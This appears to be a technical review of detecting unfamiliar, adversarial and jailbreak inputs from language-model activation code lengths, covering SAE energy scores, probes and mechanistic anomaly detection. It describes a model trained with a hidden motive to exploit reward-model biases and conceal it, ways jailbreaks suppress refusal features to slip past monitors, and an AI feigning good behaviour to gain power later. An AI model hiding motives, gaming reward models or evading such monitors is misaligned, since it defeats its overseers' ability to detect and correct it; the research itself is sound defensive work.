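A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can identify individual directions, as the second coder in the 4,096-dimension example did. It converts an activation x into a long list of strengths z, most of them zero, and reconstructs the activation as Dz, where each column of the dictionary matrix D is called a feature. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B that Suresh and colleagues used has 65,536 features, so identifying one takes 16 bits.

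Ayonrinde and colleagues treat this as a communication protocol. The sender and receiver share the dictionary, and for each activation the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly. If k features are active out of m, and each strength takes B bits, the message takes at most about

k · (B + log₂ m) bits.

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. The bound is loose because it includes bits for the order of the features, which carries no information. Naming the features as an unordered set saves another 302 bits.

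At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues report a message length of 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but their formula gives about 2,006 bits, of which 1,999 identify the entry and 7 encode its strength. The SAE's message is still shorter, so the correction does not change their conclusion that using the fewest active features does not necessarily give the shortest message.

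The comparison favours the SAE because its message leaves out the reconstruction error. This SAE explains 93% of the variance in the activations. If all 768 coordinates had equal variance, coding the error would take about 1,470 fewer bits than coding the full activation, which is only slightly more than the 1,405 bits in the SAE's message. This is a rough estimate, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A monitor based on true code length has to include the bits for the error.

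The number of active features can also be a poor measure of code length. Take two independent features that are each active half the time. Describing them takes 2 bits, and on average one is active. An SAE could instead learn three features that are never active together, one for each original feature alone and one for the pair. The average number active falls to 0.75, but coding the three separately takes 2.43 bits.

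Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to choose between SAEs, not to detect anomalies. They trained SAEs of different sizes on handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Descriptions from small SAEs had to include many feature strengths per image, while those from very large SAEs needed many bits to identify the features. An SAE of intermediate size gave the shortest descriptions, and its features resembled pen strokes.

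### The SAE energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine the error and the active features in what they call an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training activations on which that feature is active. The paper gives no derivation for the second term, but it closely resembles the code length needed to specify which features are active.

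To derive that cost, suppose that the features are independent. A coder then spends −log₂ pᵢ bits to report that feature i is active and −log₂(1 − pᵢ) to report that it is not. Let aᵢ be 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one. The total is

Σ [−aᵢ log₂ pᵢ − (1 − aᵢ) log₂(1 − pᵢ)] = Σ −log₂(1 − pᵢ) + Σ aᵢ log₂((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

The first sum on the right is the same for every activation, so only the second affects the ranking. The second sum is the same as the second term of the energy score, except that it uses aᵢ, which is 0 or 1, instead of the strength zᵢ. A feature that is active once in a thousand tokens adds about 10 bits whenever it appears.

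Weighting by strength changes the result considerably. The table uses base-2 logarithms and leaves out the constant. The rare features are active on 0.1% of tokens and the common one on 90%.

| Active features | Cost of naming them (bits) | Second term of the energy score |
|---|---|---|
| One rare feature, strength 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| One rare feature, strength 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Twenty rare features, strength 0.05 each | 199 | 10 |
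| One common feature, strength 50 | −3 | −158 |

The energy score barely changes when many rare features are weakly active, even though identifying them would take many bits. It also falls without limit as a common feature gets stronger, so an extreme value of that feature makes the activation look more normal. A true code would use bits to identify each feature and, separately, extra bits to encode a strength that is unusual for that feature.

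The weighted term can be interpreted as a code length. With natural logarithms, and for features active less than half the time, it matches a code for exponentially distributed strengths with a mean of 1 / ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ). For the rare feature in the table, that mean is 0.14. Using the score therefore amounts to assuming that rare features are usually faint, but a feature for a rare topic could well be strong whenever the topic comes up.

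The balance between the two terms is also somewhat arbitrary. If s is the median squared length of the error, the error term is about 1 for a typical activation. Clean stories had an average energy of 527.9 in the small GPT-2 experiment, so nearly all of the score would come from the features. In a Gaussian code for 4,096 equally noisy coordinates, a typical error takes 2,955 bits, and a 10% larger squared error adds 295. SAE errors are not equally noisy in every direction, so this figure is too high, but it shows how much dividing by the median can reduce the error term's weight.

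The energy score can still be a useful detector, and it did separate misspelled stories from clean ones. It also measures something different from Mahalanobis distance. Suresh and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07 between the two scores on stories with typos in 20% of words, though it rose to 0.66 when 80% of words had typos. SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different features, but their energy scores had almost the same distributions.

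Whether the number of active features is informative also depends on the type of SAE. A top-k SAE keeps the k strongest features of every activation and sets the others to zero, so the count is always k, for typos and clean text alike. Suresh and colleagues therefore used only SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which discourages large strengths but lets the count vary. A top-k SAE still shows which features are active, and fifty rare features take more bits to encode than fifty common ones. Its reconstruction error can also still be used.

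### Errors that have nothing to do with novelty

One objection to these scores is that SAEs make large errors on ordinary text. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied these errors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear formula on 150,000 activations to predict the size of the error from the activation, then tested it on another 97,000. The formula explained 70% to 95% of the variation in squared error, depending on the model, layer and SAE. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary would not solve the problem.

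A threshold on the raw error would therefore keep flagging the same kinds of normal token. One remedy is to predict each token's error from normal data and score only the excess over that prediction. If the prediction explains 70% to 95% of the variance, the standard deviation of the remaining error is 55% to 22% of the original. The same unexpected increase in error is then about two to four times as large relative to normal variation.

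This correction could also remove part of the signal. Engels and colleagues split the error into a linear function of the activation and a remainder. Their experiments suggest that features the SAE has not learned lie mainly in the linear part. An SAE trained on the remainder alone reconstructed it less well and found less interpretable features. If a rare feature appears in the normal data but not in the dictionary, the fitted formula may already predict the error it causes, so a later surge in that feature would raise the predicted error along with the actual error. The correction is less likely to hide an entirely new direction, because normal data don't determine a reliable weight for it.

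SAEs reconstruct early tokens with less error than later ones, which is why Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text. Many chat prompts are shorter than that, so a monitor should compare tokens at similar positions.

Engels and colleagues describe a finding by Gurnee that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the next-token predictions more than a random error of the same size does. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeated the test with random errors that matched the spread of real activations. The gap largely closed, and almost vanished at layer 6, though the results varied by layer. This suggests that SAE errors tend to point in directions in which real activations vary, so a coder should fit a covariance matrix to the errors instead of treating them as equal noise in every direction.

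### Features missing from the dictionary

Code length can reveal an anomaly even if the SAE was trained only on normal data and has no feature for it. If the existing features describe the anomaly's activation badly, the SAE has to combine several unrelated ones, leave a larger error, or both, and each of these adds bits. The method fails when the anomaly is a new combination of familiar features, because the bits for naming the active features are counted as if the features were independent. Krimp has the same problem with people who drink both Coke and Pepsi.

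An operator can also train the dictionary on all traffic, including requests that nobody has checked, and estimate each pᵢ from trusted data alone. A feature that the SAE learned from attacks would then have a pᵢ close to zero and a very long code. This works only if attacks are common enough in the unchecked traffic for the SAE to learn a feature for them.

A generic dictionary can miss a concept. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted hidden motive. The model had been trained on fabricated research about the biases of reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training, and had been taught to exploit those biases and hide that it did so. An SAE trained on generic text had features for individual habits, such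 as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting reward models. Giving automated investigators the SAE did not reliably help them find the motive.

This is good evidence that a generic dictionary may have no readable feature for an important concept. It is weaker evidence against using code length, because the investigators looked for readable features instead of measuring whether the planted concept increased the error or the number of active features.

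### Descriptions in English

In the same experiment, a natural language autoencoder did help the investigators. It describes an activation in ordinary text instead of dictionary entries. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a description of up to about 500 tokens, and a second, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by another model, then used reinforcement learning to reduce the reconstruction error. After training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance. Both models started as copies of the model under study, so their weights already contained some knowledge of the planted research, which the SAE lacked.

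Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system could supply an anomaly score, though they don't propose one. The code length would be the number of bits needed to encode an activation's text description under a language model, plus the bits needed to encode the remaining error. An unfamiliar activation might have a longer code because its description is unusual or its error is large.

Such a score would have several weaknesses. Translating the descriptions into French or paraphrasing them barely affected the reconstructions, so much of a text's code length comes from its wording rather than from information about the activation. The verbaliser also samples its text at random, so the same activation would get a different score each time. It makes some false claims about the prompt, for example by naming a historical source that the prompt never mentions. The method also rescales every activation to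 the same norm before encoding it, which hides any anomaly that consists only of unusual size.

Compute is the most immediate obstacle. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The verbaliser also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which takes far more compute than generating the reply itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A monitor could instead run the verbaliser only on tokens flagged by a coder that needs less compute, and give the descriptions to a human reviewer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes in the descriptions more than specific details, especially themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

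## Detecting unfamiliar and adversarial inputs from activation code lengths

Few researchers have tested whether an activation's code length can detect unfamiliar or adversarial inputs. Suresh and colleagues ran the most direct test, using an energy score that combines a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error with a weighted sum of its active features. They tested this score on misspelled text and unfamiliar writing styles, and tested a simple count of active features on jailbreaks.

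### Misspelled stories

The main experiment used the small GPT-2 model, which has 25 million parameters and eight layers. It was trained only on clean children's stories generated by GPT-4, so typos are unfamiliar to it. This would be hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet. The model also processes text one character at a time, so a typo can't change how the text splits into tokens. Each typo swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one beside it on the keyboard, or changed the capitalisation.

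The table gives the AUROC of three scores for separating clean stories from misspelled ones. Entropy here measures how uncertain the model's predictions are.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score did best at both rates, but its lead matters less than it appears to in the table. If the scores of clean and misspelled stories follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of clean stories would catch only about 14% of stories with 20% of their words misspelled using the energy score, and about 9% using Mahalanobis distance.

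The threshold results imply that stories with typos in 80% of words score about 3.7 standard deviations above the clean average, with roughly half the spread of clean stories. A threshold of 2.5 standard deviations caught 98.2% of these misspelled stories. If scores follow a bell curve, the same threshold would catch only about 11% of stories with typos in 20% of words.

The choice of layer made little difference. Suresh and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of the eight layers and compared the resulting decisions on clean and heavily misspelled stories. Agreement between layers ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

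A second experiment suggests that the score measures something useful about unfamiliarity. The team sorted misspelled stories by energy and trained the model further on one tenth of them at a time. Prediction loss on misspelled text was 2.9% lower after training on the highest-scoring tenth than after training on the lowest-scoring tenth. When the team sorted by Mahalanobis distance instead, the difference was 1.6%.

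However, Suresh and colleagues don't report how well the code length of the text itself, a simpler detector, would work. Code length depends on how improbable each character is, while entropy measures only the model's uncertainty before it sees the character. A model trained on text without typos should give most wrong letters a very low probability, and each letter with a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits. The experiment is good evidence that typos measurably change the activations, but not that monitoring activations detects typos better than measuring the text's code length.

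### Unfamiliar styles and a larger model

Unusual writing also raised the energy score, even without any errors. These are the average scores from the small GPT-2 model:

| Text | Average energy score |
|---|---|
| Clean children's stories | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Children's stories with typos in 50% of words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

Shakespeare scored higher on average than stories in which half the words were misspelled. This is reasonable for a measure of unfamiliarity, since the model was trained only on children's stories, but it would be a false alarm in a monitor meant to detect danger. The averages also don't give an error rate. The scores of poetry and children's stories overlapped considerably, so many poems would not be flagged.

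The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data probably contained many typos. Typos in 80% of words raised the average energy of the same kind of story from 771.8 to 858.9, and the scores of clean and misspelled text overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues report no AUROC for this test.

They also counted active features while Llama answered questions from MMLU-CF, a version of the MMLU test designed to exclude questions that models may have memorised. With typos in 75% of words, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3% and the number of active features rose by about 10%. But typos could cause both changes even if Llama is no more likely to be wrong on the questions with more active features. To use the count as a warning of wrong answers, an operator would need to know whether, at the same typo rate, questions with more active features are more often wrong. Typos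 can also reduce accuracy well before they become easy to detect, since typos in only 5% of words sharply lowered Llama's accuracy on the original MMLU.

### Successful and failed jailbreaks

The jailbreak test used 9,938 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of attacks. Llama 3.1 8B responded to each prompt, and another language model classified 4,571 of the attacks as successful and 5,367 as failed. Suresh and colleagues examined the activation at each prompt's last token, just before the reply begins.

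The researchers picked the 100 SAE features that correlated most strongly with jailbreak success. Successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of these features on average, and failed ones activated 5.3. Picking features this way guarantees some difference on the prompts used to pick them, but the total number of active features was also higher for successful jailbreaks. The one-class support vector machine that used only the count of extra features classified 67.8% of prompts correctly, compared with 54% for always guessing that the attack had failed.

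Every prompt in this test was an attack, so the result doesn't measure how often the detector would flag ordinary requests. The false positives are also misleading, because they are failed jailbreaks, and flagging those would do little harm in practice.

The extra features may come from the answer the model is about to give rather than from unfamiliarity. By the last token of the prompt, the model has already computed much of what determines the start of its reply. Refusals are much alike whatever the request, while answers depend on the content, so preparing an answer could activate more features than preparing a refusal. If so, harmless requests that the model is about to answer would also activate many features. Running the same count on them would test this.

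Suresh and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to move the features of successful jailbreaks towards the average for failed ones. On 1,988 unseen prompts, the jailbreak success rate dropped from 46% to 7%. Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful fell slightly, from 3.5% to 3.0%, so the model had not simply learned to refuse more often. These results make the method promising as a defence and are good evidence that these activations affect whether the model complies. But they fit both explanations, because moving activations towards those that precede a refusal should produce refusals whether or not the original prompts were unfamiliar.

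### Features that a jailbreak switches off

A jailbreak can also work by suppressing features. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) looks for safety features that should be active on a harmful prompt but are not. It cites earlier evidence that features involved in refusal weaken under jailbreaks.

A coder that treats features as independent can hardly detect the suppression of a feature. Suppose a refusal feature is active on 1% of normal tokens. Encoding its presence takes −log₂ 0.01 = 6.6 bits, but encoding its absence takes only −log₂ 0.99 = 0.014 bits. Suppressing the feature therefore makes the code slightly shorter than it would be if the feature were active as it should be.

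A coder that models which features occur together could do better. If the refusal feature is active on 99% of the trusted prompts that ask for something harmful, its absence on a new prompt of that kind would add 6.6 bits to the code length. The normal data would have to include harmful requests that the model refused, and a sample of ordinary traffic may not contain enough of them.

With labelled examples, researchers can also search for the relevant features directly. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) selects features by comparing a harmful request with a jailbreak that contains the same request, then adjusts those features while the model runs. Its main selection method requires the original request to appear word for word in the jailbreak, so it can't use attacks that rewrite the request completely. The method still did better than the alternatives on some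 rewritten attacks.

### Comparing active features with a class average

Detectors can use an SAE's features without measuring code length. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* does this for image classifiers with a method called SAID. SAID trains an SAE at each of several layers and records the average feature strengths for each class of normal image. For a new image, it measures the cosine similarity between the image's features and the average for the class the classifier predicts. It then averages the similarities over the layers and flags images with low values.

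Cosine similarity depends on the relative strengths of features and ignores their overall size. SAID uses top-k SAEs, so the number of active features is fixed. It can therefore detect only that the wrong features are active or that their proportions are wrong. A coder could use similar information by estimating how often each feature is active within each class. It would then give a shorter code to an image with the usual features of its predicted class.

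The tests used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as normal data and eight other collections as foreign images. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, SAID had an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for Mahalanobis distance. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, SAID also accepted 26.4% of foreign images, while Mahalanobis distance accepted 35.2%. On ResNet-50, an older type of network, SAID's AUROC was 0.896, only slightly higher than the 0.893 of the best competing method.

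Most of SAID's lead came from close-ups of textures, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and medical images, which look very different from most ImageNet photographs. On the collection most similar to ImageNet, SAID and a variant of Mahalanobis distance both had an AUROC of 0.726. Some of the gain came from using several layers. Textures stood out more in early layers, while some unfamiliar objects stood out most in the last one. A nearest-neighbour detector also improved when it used more layers, but it still did worse than SAID.

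*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) applies a related method to the single vector a vision transformer uses to summarise an image. It reports that unfamiliar images usually activate the characteristic features of the class the classifier assigns them to, which helps explain the classifier's mistake. But they activate these features more weakly and more evenly than real members of the class do.

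Their score takes the strongest features of the predicted class and converts the strengths into shares that add up to 1. If P holds the image's shares and Q the class average's, the score is

Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ).

This is relative entropy again, applied to feature shares. Suppose a class has three main features with usual shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An image with equal shares of all three scores 0.35 bits. An image with every feature at half its usual strength scores zero because its shares are unchanged. The method therefore ignores overall weakness and measures only how far the shares differ from the usual ones.

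On a vision transformer with ImageNet as normal data, this score accepted 41.0% of foreign images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal ones. The best alternative, relative Mahalanobis distance, accepted 43.4% but had a slightly higher AUROC (0.876 against 0.873). On Swin, another type of transformer, relative Mahalanobis distance did better on both measures. It is an activation's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to a single Gaussian for all classes, so it too compares two code lengths. Oh and colleagues chose some settings partly by how well the detector performed, which may account for part of the score's small lead on the first transformer.

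### Features that follow one another across layers

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* describes a detector for requests outside the subjects an operator wants a language model to handle. The detector uses how SAE features change from one layer to the next. At each layer, it averages the features over the tokens, drops those that are common in all text, and keeps the ten strongest. From text on the permitted subjects, it estimates the probability p(j|i) that feature j is active in a layer when feature i was active in the layer before. A new text's score is the average of −log p(j|i) over all 100 pairs of features in neighbouring layers.

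The score resembles a code length because each term is the code length of a transition, but it is not the length of a real message. A real coder would encode each of the ten features in a layer once, but this score counts each one ten times, once for every feature in the previous layer.

With a simpler score, checking only whether individual features had occurred in in-scope text gave an average AUROC of 0.845. Checking pairs of features from neighbouring layers raised it to 0.916, and checking sequences over three layers gave 0.913. Most of the additional information therefore seems to come from single steps between layers.

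The main competing method was a likelihood ratio, which compares a text's probability under the original language model with its probability under a copy fine-tuned on in-scope text. It also compares two code lengths, but computes them from the text's probabilities instead of the activations. When in-scope text came from online discussion groups and out-of-scope text came from other sources, such as film reviews, the likelihood ratio was almost perfect, with AUROCs above 0.997. The transition score for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, had AUROCs from 0.917 to 0.985.

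The transition score separated topics within one collection of news stories better than the likelihood ratio did. With one of four topics in scope at a time, its AUROC for Gemma 2 2B ranged from 0.88 to 0.98, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 for the likelihood ratio. Some of its apparent errors were reasonable, such as classifying technology stories about a company's quarterly profits as in scope when the only topic in scope was business.

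It did much worse on CLINC150, a collection of requests with 150 narrow purposes, such as particular banking queries. Its AUROC was 0.739, compared with 0.866 for the likelihood ratio. The paper attributes the poor result to the SAE's features being too broad to distinguish so many purposes. Operators who need fine distinctions may do better with the likelihood ratio, although it requires a fine-tuned copy of the model.

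In another test, one version of the detector reached an average AUROC of 0.912 with SAE features but 0.753 with the 32 largest entries of the raw activation. This difference is weak evidence that SAEs are necessary, because recording only which raw entries are largest discards most of the information in an activation.

### Activation ranges

*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) scores inputs without a compressor or SAE. It runs normal data through a trained network and records the range in which each neuron's output usually falls, for example between its 1st and 99th percentiles. A new input's score is the number of neurons whose outputs fall outside their recorded ranges.

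This count is equivalent to a crude code length. If each neuron is outside its range on 2% of normal inputs and the neurons are independent, it takes 5.64 bits to report an output outside the range and 0.03 bits to report one inside. Each additional neuron outside its range therefore adds about 5.6 bits. The code does not record how far outside the range an output is or whether an unusual combination of neurons is active.

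On 12 tabular datasets, Hinkamp and colleagues report an average AUROC of at least 0.79 for each of three network sizes, while the best of 18 other detectors, an autoencoder, averaged 0.76. Scoring took about 2 milliseconds, roughly a hundredth of the autoencoder's time. The fastest of the other detectors, at 3.7 milliseconds, was DeepSVDD, which trains a separate network to map normal data close to a single point.

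The range method's lead was larger on images. With ImageNet photographs as normal data and pictures of space as anomalies, it scored between 0.909 and 0.963, depending on its settings. The autoencoder scored 0.186, much worse than guessing, probably because large dark areas are easy to reconstruct. If so, this is the same failure as when Glow gave house numbers short codes. On optical illusions involving animals, however, a standard method called isolation forest scored 0.999, slightly better than the range method.

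The image test compared the range method with only three detectors, none of which read the classifier's activations. The result therefore supports using a network's activations, but it doesn't support choosing ranges over Mahalanobis distance. None of the tests included language models.

### Typical prompts

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) fits a detector to about 40,000 safe prompts and flags anything sufficiently different. The detector uses embeddings of each prompt from three separate models, rather than the monitored model's activations. Four measures based on nearest neighbours describe how a prompt's embedding relates to those of safe prompts, and a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine turns the measures into a score.

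On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, a threshold that caught 95% of harmful texts flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best alternative. For harmful prompts about programming, the AUROC was 0.996. Results varied by less than 2% across more than 14 languages, even though all the safe training text was in English. The software added less than 6% to the language model's running time, even when it checked the output every 20 tokens.

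The OffensEval comparison is probably too easy, because the safe examples came from collections of instructions for AI assistants while the harmful ones were social media posts. A detector could separate the two by style or format without recognising anything offensive. Harmless social media posts would be a better control. However, the method reduced false refusals by 75% compared with traditional methods on OR-Bench, a test with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so it does not rely on superficial differences alone.

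Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks must depart from ordinary language to work. That is true of many jailbreaks, but harmful requests about cybersecurity can closely resemble legitimate ones. Two of the four measures also depend on a prompt's nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test, so the score can change with the rest of the batch. This makes the method harder to apply to one request at a time.

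### SAE features against raw activations

Labelled examples allow a more direct test of whether SAE features preserve the information that a monitor needs. Rahman (2026), in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, introduces SAEGuardBench, a comparison of eight detection methods on six data sets. It includes linear probes, which learn a weight for each number in their input and add up the results. On every model tested, probes detected jailbreaks less well from SAE features than from raw activations:

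| Model | AUROC with raw activations | AUROC with SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Neither wider SAEs nor nonlinear classifiers closed the gap. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* similarly found that SAE features did not seem to help probes, even when examples were few or labels were very unreliable. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Partly as a result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

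None of these comparisons tested code length, but they are relevant to it because the second term of the energy score is also a linear probe. It is a weighted sum of SAE features, with weights based on how rare each feature is in normal data. Labelled training can find better weights for the attacks in its examples, so if those weights work badly, weights based on rarity are unlikely to do much better. The main exception is a trained probe that overfits its examples and then fails on new kinds of attack, which could explain the score below 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B.

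Rahman attributes the gap to SAE training, which rewards reconstructing as much of the activation's variance as possible. An SAE can therefore discard a direction with little variance even if it separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. In an analysis of safety-relevant directions, one component accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstructions but 58% of that in the errors.

If this explanation is right, the missing information is in the reconstruction error, which a full code length includes. The energy score uses only the error's size, while a coder with a covariance matrix for the errors would also use its direction. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to detectors that use only SAE features, such as SAID.

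Rahman suggests using a probe on raw activations to flag prompts and an SAE only to explain the flags. The probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets, and for 98% of harmful prompts, the ten strongest SAE features included one related to safety. This is sensible for known kinds of attack, but the probe needs labelled attacks, so it doesn't replace a detector trained only on normal data.

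### Unusual activations and unfamiliar inputs

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach of detecting unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's activations or uncertainty. Such detectors measure whether an input produces unusual activations or an unconfident prediction, but they are meant to determine whether it comes from a different source from the training data. A classifier trained only to distinguish cats from dogs might confidently label an aeroplane as a cat, because it never had to represent what makes aeroplanes different.

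In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. No code for those activations can separate inputs that the network represents in the same way. To estimate how common this problem is, they trained linear classifiers on labelled activations from normal and foreign images. Even these classifiers could not fully separate the two groups on difficult data sets.

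Their other objection applies when the activations do contain the difference. Mahalanobis distance includes many directions that are irrelevant to the particular anomaly, and variation in them hides the signal, as when only one of 4,096 directions shifts by a large amount. Keeping only the most useful principal components raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing them required examples of the foreign images, and the components that worked best for one foreign data set reduced detection on others.

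The first objection is probably weaker for language models than for image classifiers. Predicting the next word in all kinds of text requires far more distinctions than sorting images into three classes, so a language model is more likely to represent what makes a request unusual. The second objection applies to both. Comparing the normal code with one that can describe a few unusual directions partly answers it, because that code can ignore directions that save no bits. However, this comparison can find only anomalies that are simple in the chosen features.

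### Earlier detectors of adversarial images

Reconstruction was already a popular defence against adversarial images in 2017. MagNet, by Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen, trained autoencoders on normal images and rejected inputs that the autoencoders reconstructed poorly. It gave the classifier reconstructions of the remaining images, to remove small adversarial changes. Feature squeezing, by Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi, simplified an image by reducing its colours or smoothing it, then flagged the image if the classifier's prediction changed too much. Attackers who knew how these two defences worked later defeated both. In 2020, Philip Sperl, Jan-Philipp Schulze and Konstantin Böttinger introduced A3, which detects anomalies from a network's activations. A second network reads these activations and decides whether the input is normal, while a third supplies artificial anomalies for training.

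### Results by method

Scores in the table are AUROCs unless shown as percentages. They are comparable only within a row, because the data and task difficulty differ between rows.

| Method | Target | Data | Score | Alternative on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, Suresh and colleagues | Misspelled text | Children's stories with typos in 20% or 80% of words, small GPT-2 | 0.815 or 0.999 | Mahalanobis distance: 0.762 or 0.982 |
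| Count of extra features, Suresh and colleagues | Successful jailbreaks among attempted ones | WildJailbreak, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% correct | Always guessing failure: 54% correct |
| SAID, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* | Foreign images | ImageNet and eight other collections, vision transformer | 0.924 | Mahalanobis distance: 0.894 |
| Class profiles, Oh and colleagues | Foreign images | ImageNet and five other collections, vision transformer | 0.873 | Relative Mahalanobis distance: 0.876 |
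| Layer transitions, *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* | Out-of-scope text | News stories with one topic in scope, Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 to 0.98 | Likelihood ratio: 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Activation ranges, Hinkamp and colleagues | Foreign images | ImageNet photographs, space pictures and optical illusions | 0.936 to 0.971 | DeepSVDD: 0.683 |
| Typicality of embeddings, Ganguly and colleagues | Offensive text | Safe instructions and OffensEval posts | 2.0% of safe prompts flagged when catching 95% of harmful texts | Best alternative: 75.2% flagged |
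| Probe on SAE features, Rahman | Jailbreaks | SAEGuardBench, four language models | 0.477 to 0.949 | Probe on raw activations: 0.867 to 1.000 |

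## Detecting an unusual mechanism behind an ordinary answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of finding ordinary answers that a model reached in an abnormal way. Researchers have proposed measuring explanations of a model's behaviour in bits, but nobody has turned this into a working detector. In experiments, simpler scores, including Gaussian code lengths, have detected some planted mechanisms almost perfectly and missed others completely.

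### The diamond and the cameras

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed the problem in 2022, using the model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The model correctly predicts that the cameras will keep showing a diamond, so its output is the same as if there had been no theft. On trusted data, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same atoms, whereas during the theft it does so because the robber made the fake to match.

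More generally, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts a diamond. On trusted data, f(x) varies around an average, and some set of reasons explains the variation. For a new input, we ask how much of the difference between f(x) and the average those same reasons explain. This differs from asking whether x is unusual, because a model can handle a strange input in the normal way or an ordinary input in an abnormal way.

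An ordinary-looking activation can come from an unusual mechanism. One of Christiano's examples is a language model writing a story in which a character answers a question wrongly. The error may occur because the model can't produce the right answer, or because it can but predicts that the character wouldn't know it. Both kinds of error are common in fiction. If every wrong answer in the trusted data had the first cause, one with the second cause is a mechanistic anomaly. A coder that treats features as independent may still give it an ordinary code length, because the activations for the two kinds of error may differ only in how a few familiar features combine.

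It is also unclear what should count as the same reason. In the essay *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, imagines robbers attacking the vault with nanobots for the first time and an AI guard defeating them with its own nanobots. The diamond stays in place for a reason absent from the trusted data, yet nothing has gone wrong. A definition of "the usual reason" narrow enough to exclude tampering might also exclude this defense and cause constant false alarms. A broad definition could fail to flag an AI that turns on its operators, because if it had behaved well only to gain power later, it may have been acting for the same reason throughout.

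ARC proposes distinguishing tampering from harmless novelty by removing some of the AI's actions. If the AI was tampering with the cameras, the remaining actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. An honest defence with actions removed may let the robber take the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. Matolcsi points out that this test would wrongly flag an AI that was protecting the cameras from a robber's tampering, since removing half of that defence also leaves the cameras showing different things.

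### Surprise accounting

Checking whether the normal explanation applies requires some way to measure explanations. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes one in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation is the number of free choices in it, or how often something in it worked out for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation is the number of bits needed to encode the model's behaviour for someone who knows the explanation. An explanation doesn't have to be a proof. It rests on the assumption that parts of the network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation, so later discoveries can overturn it.

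ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

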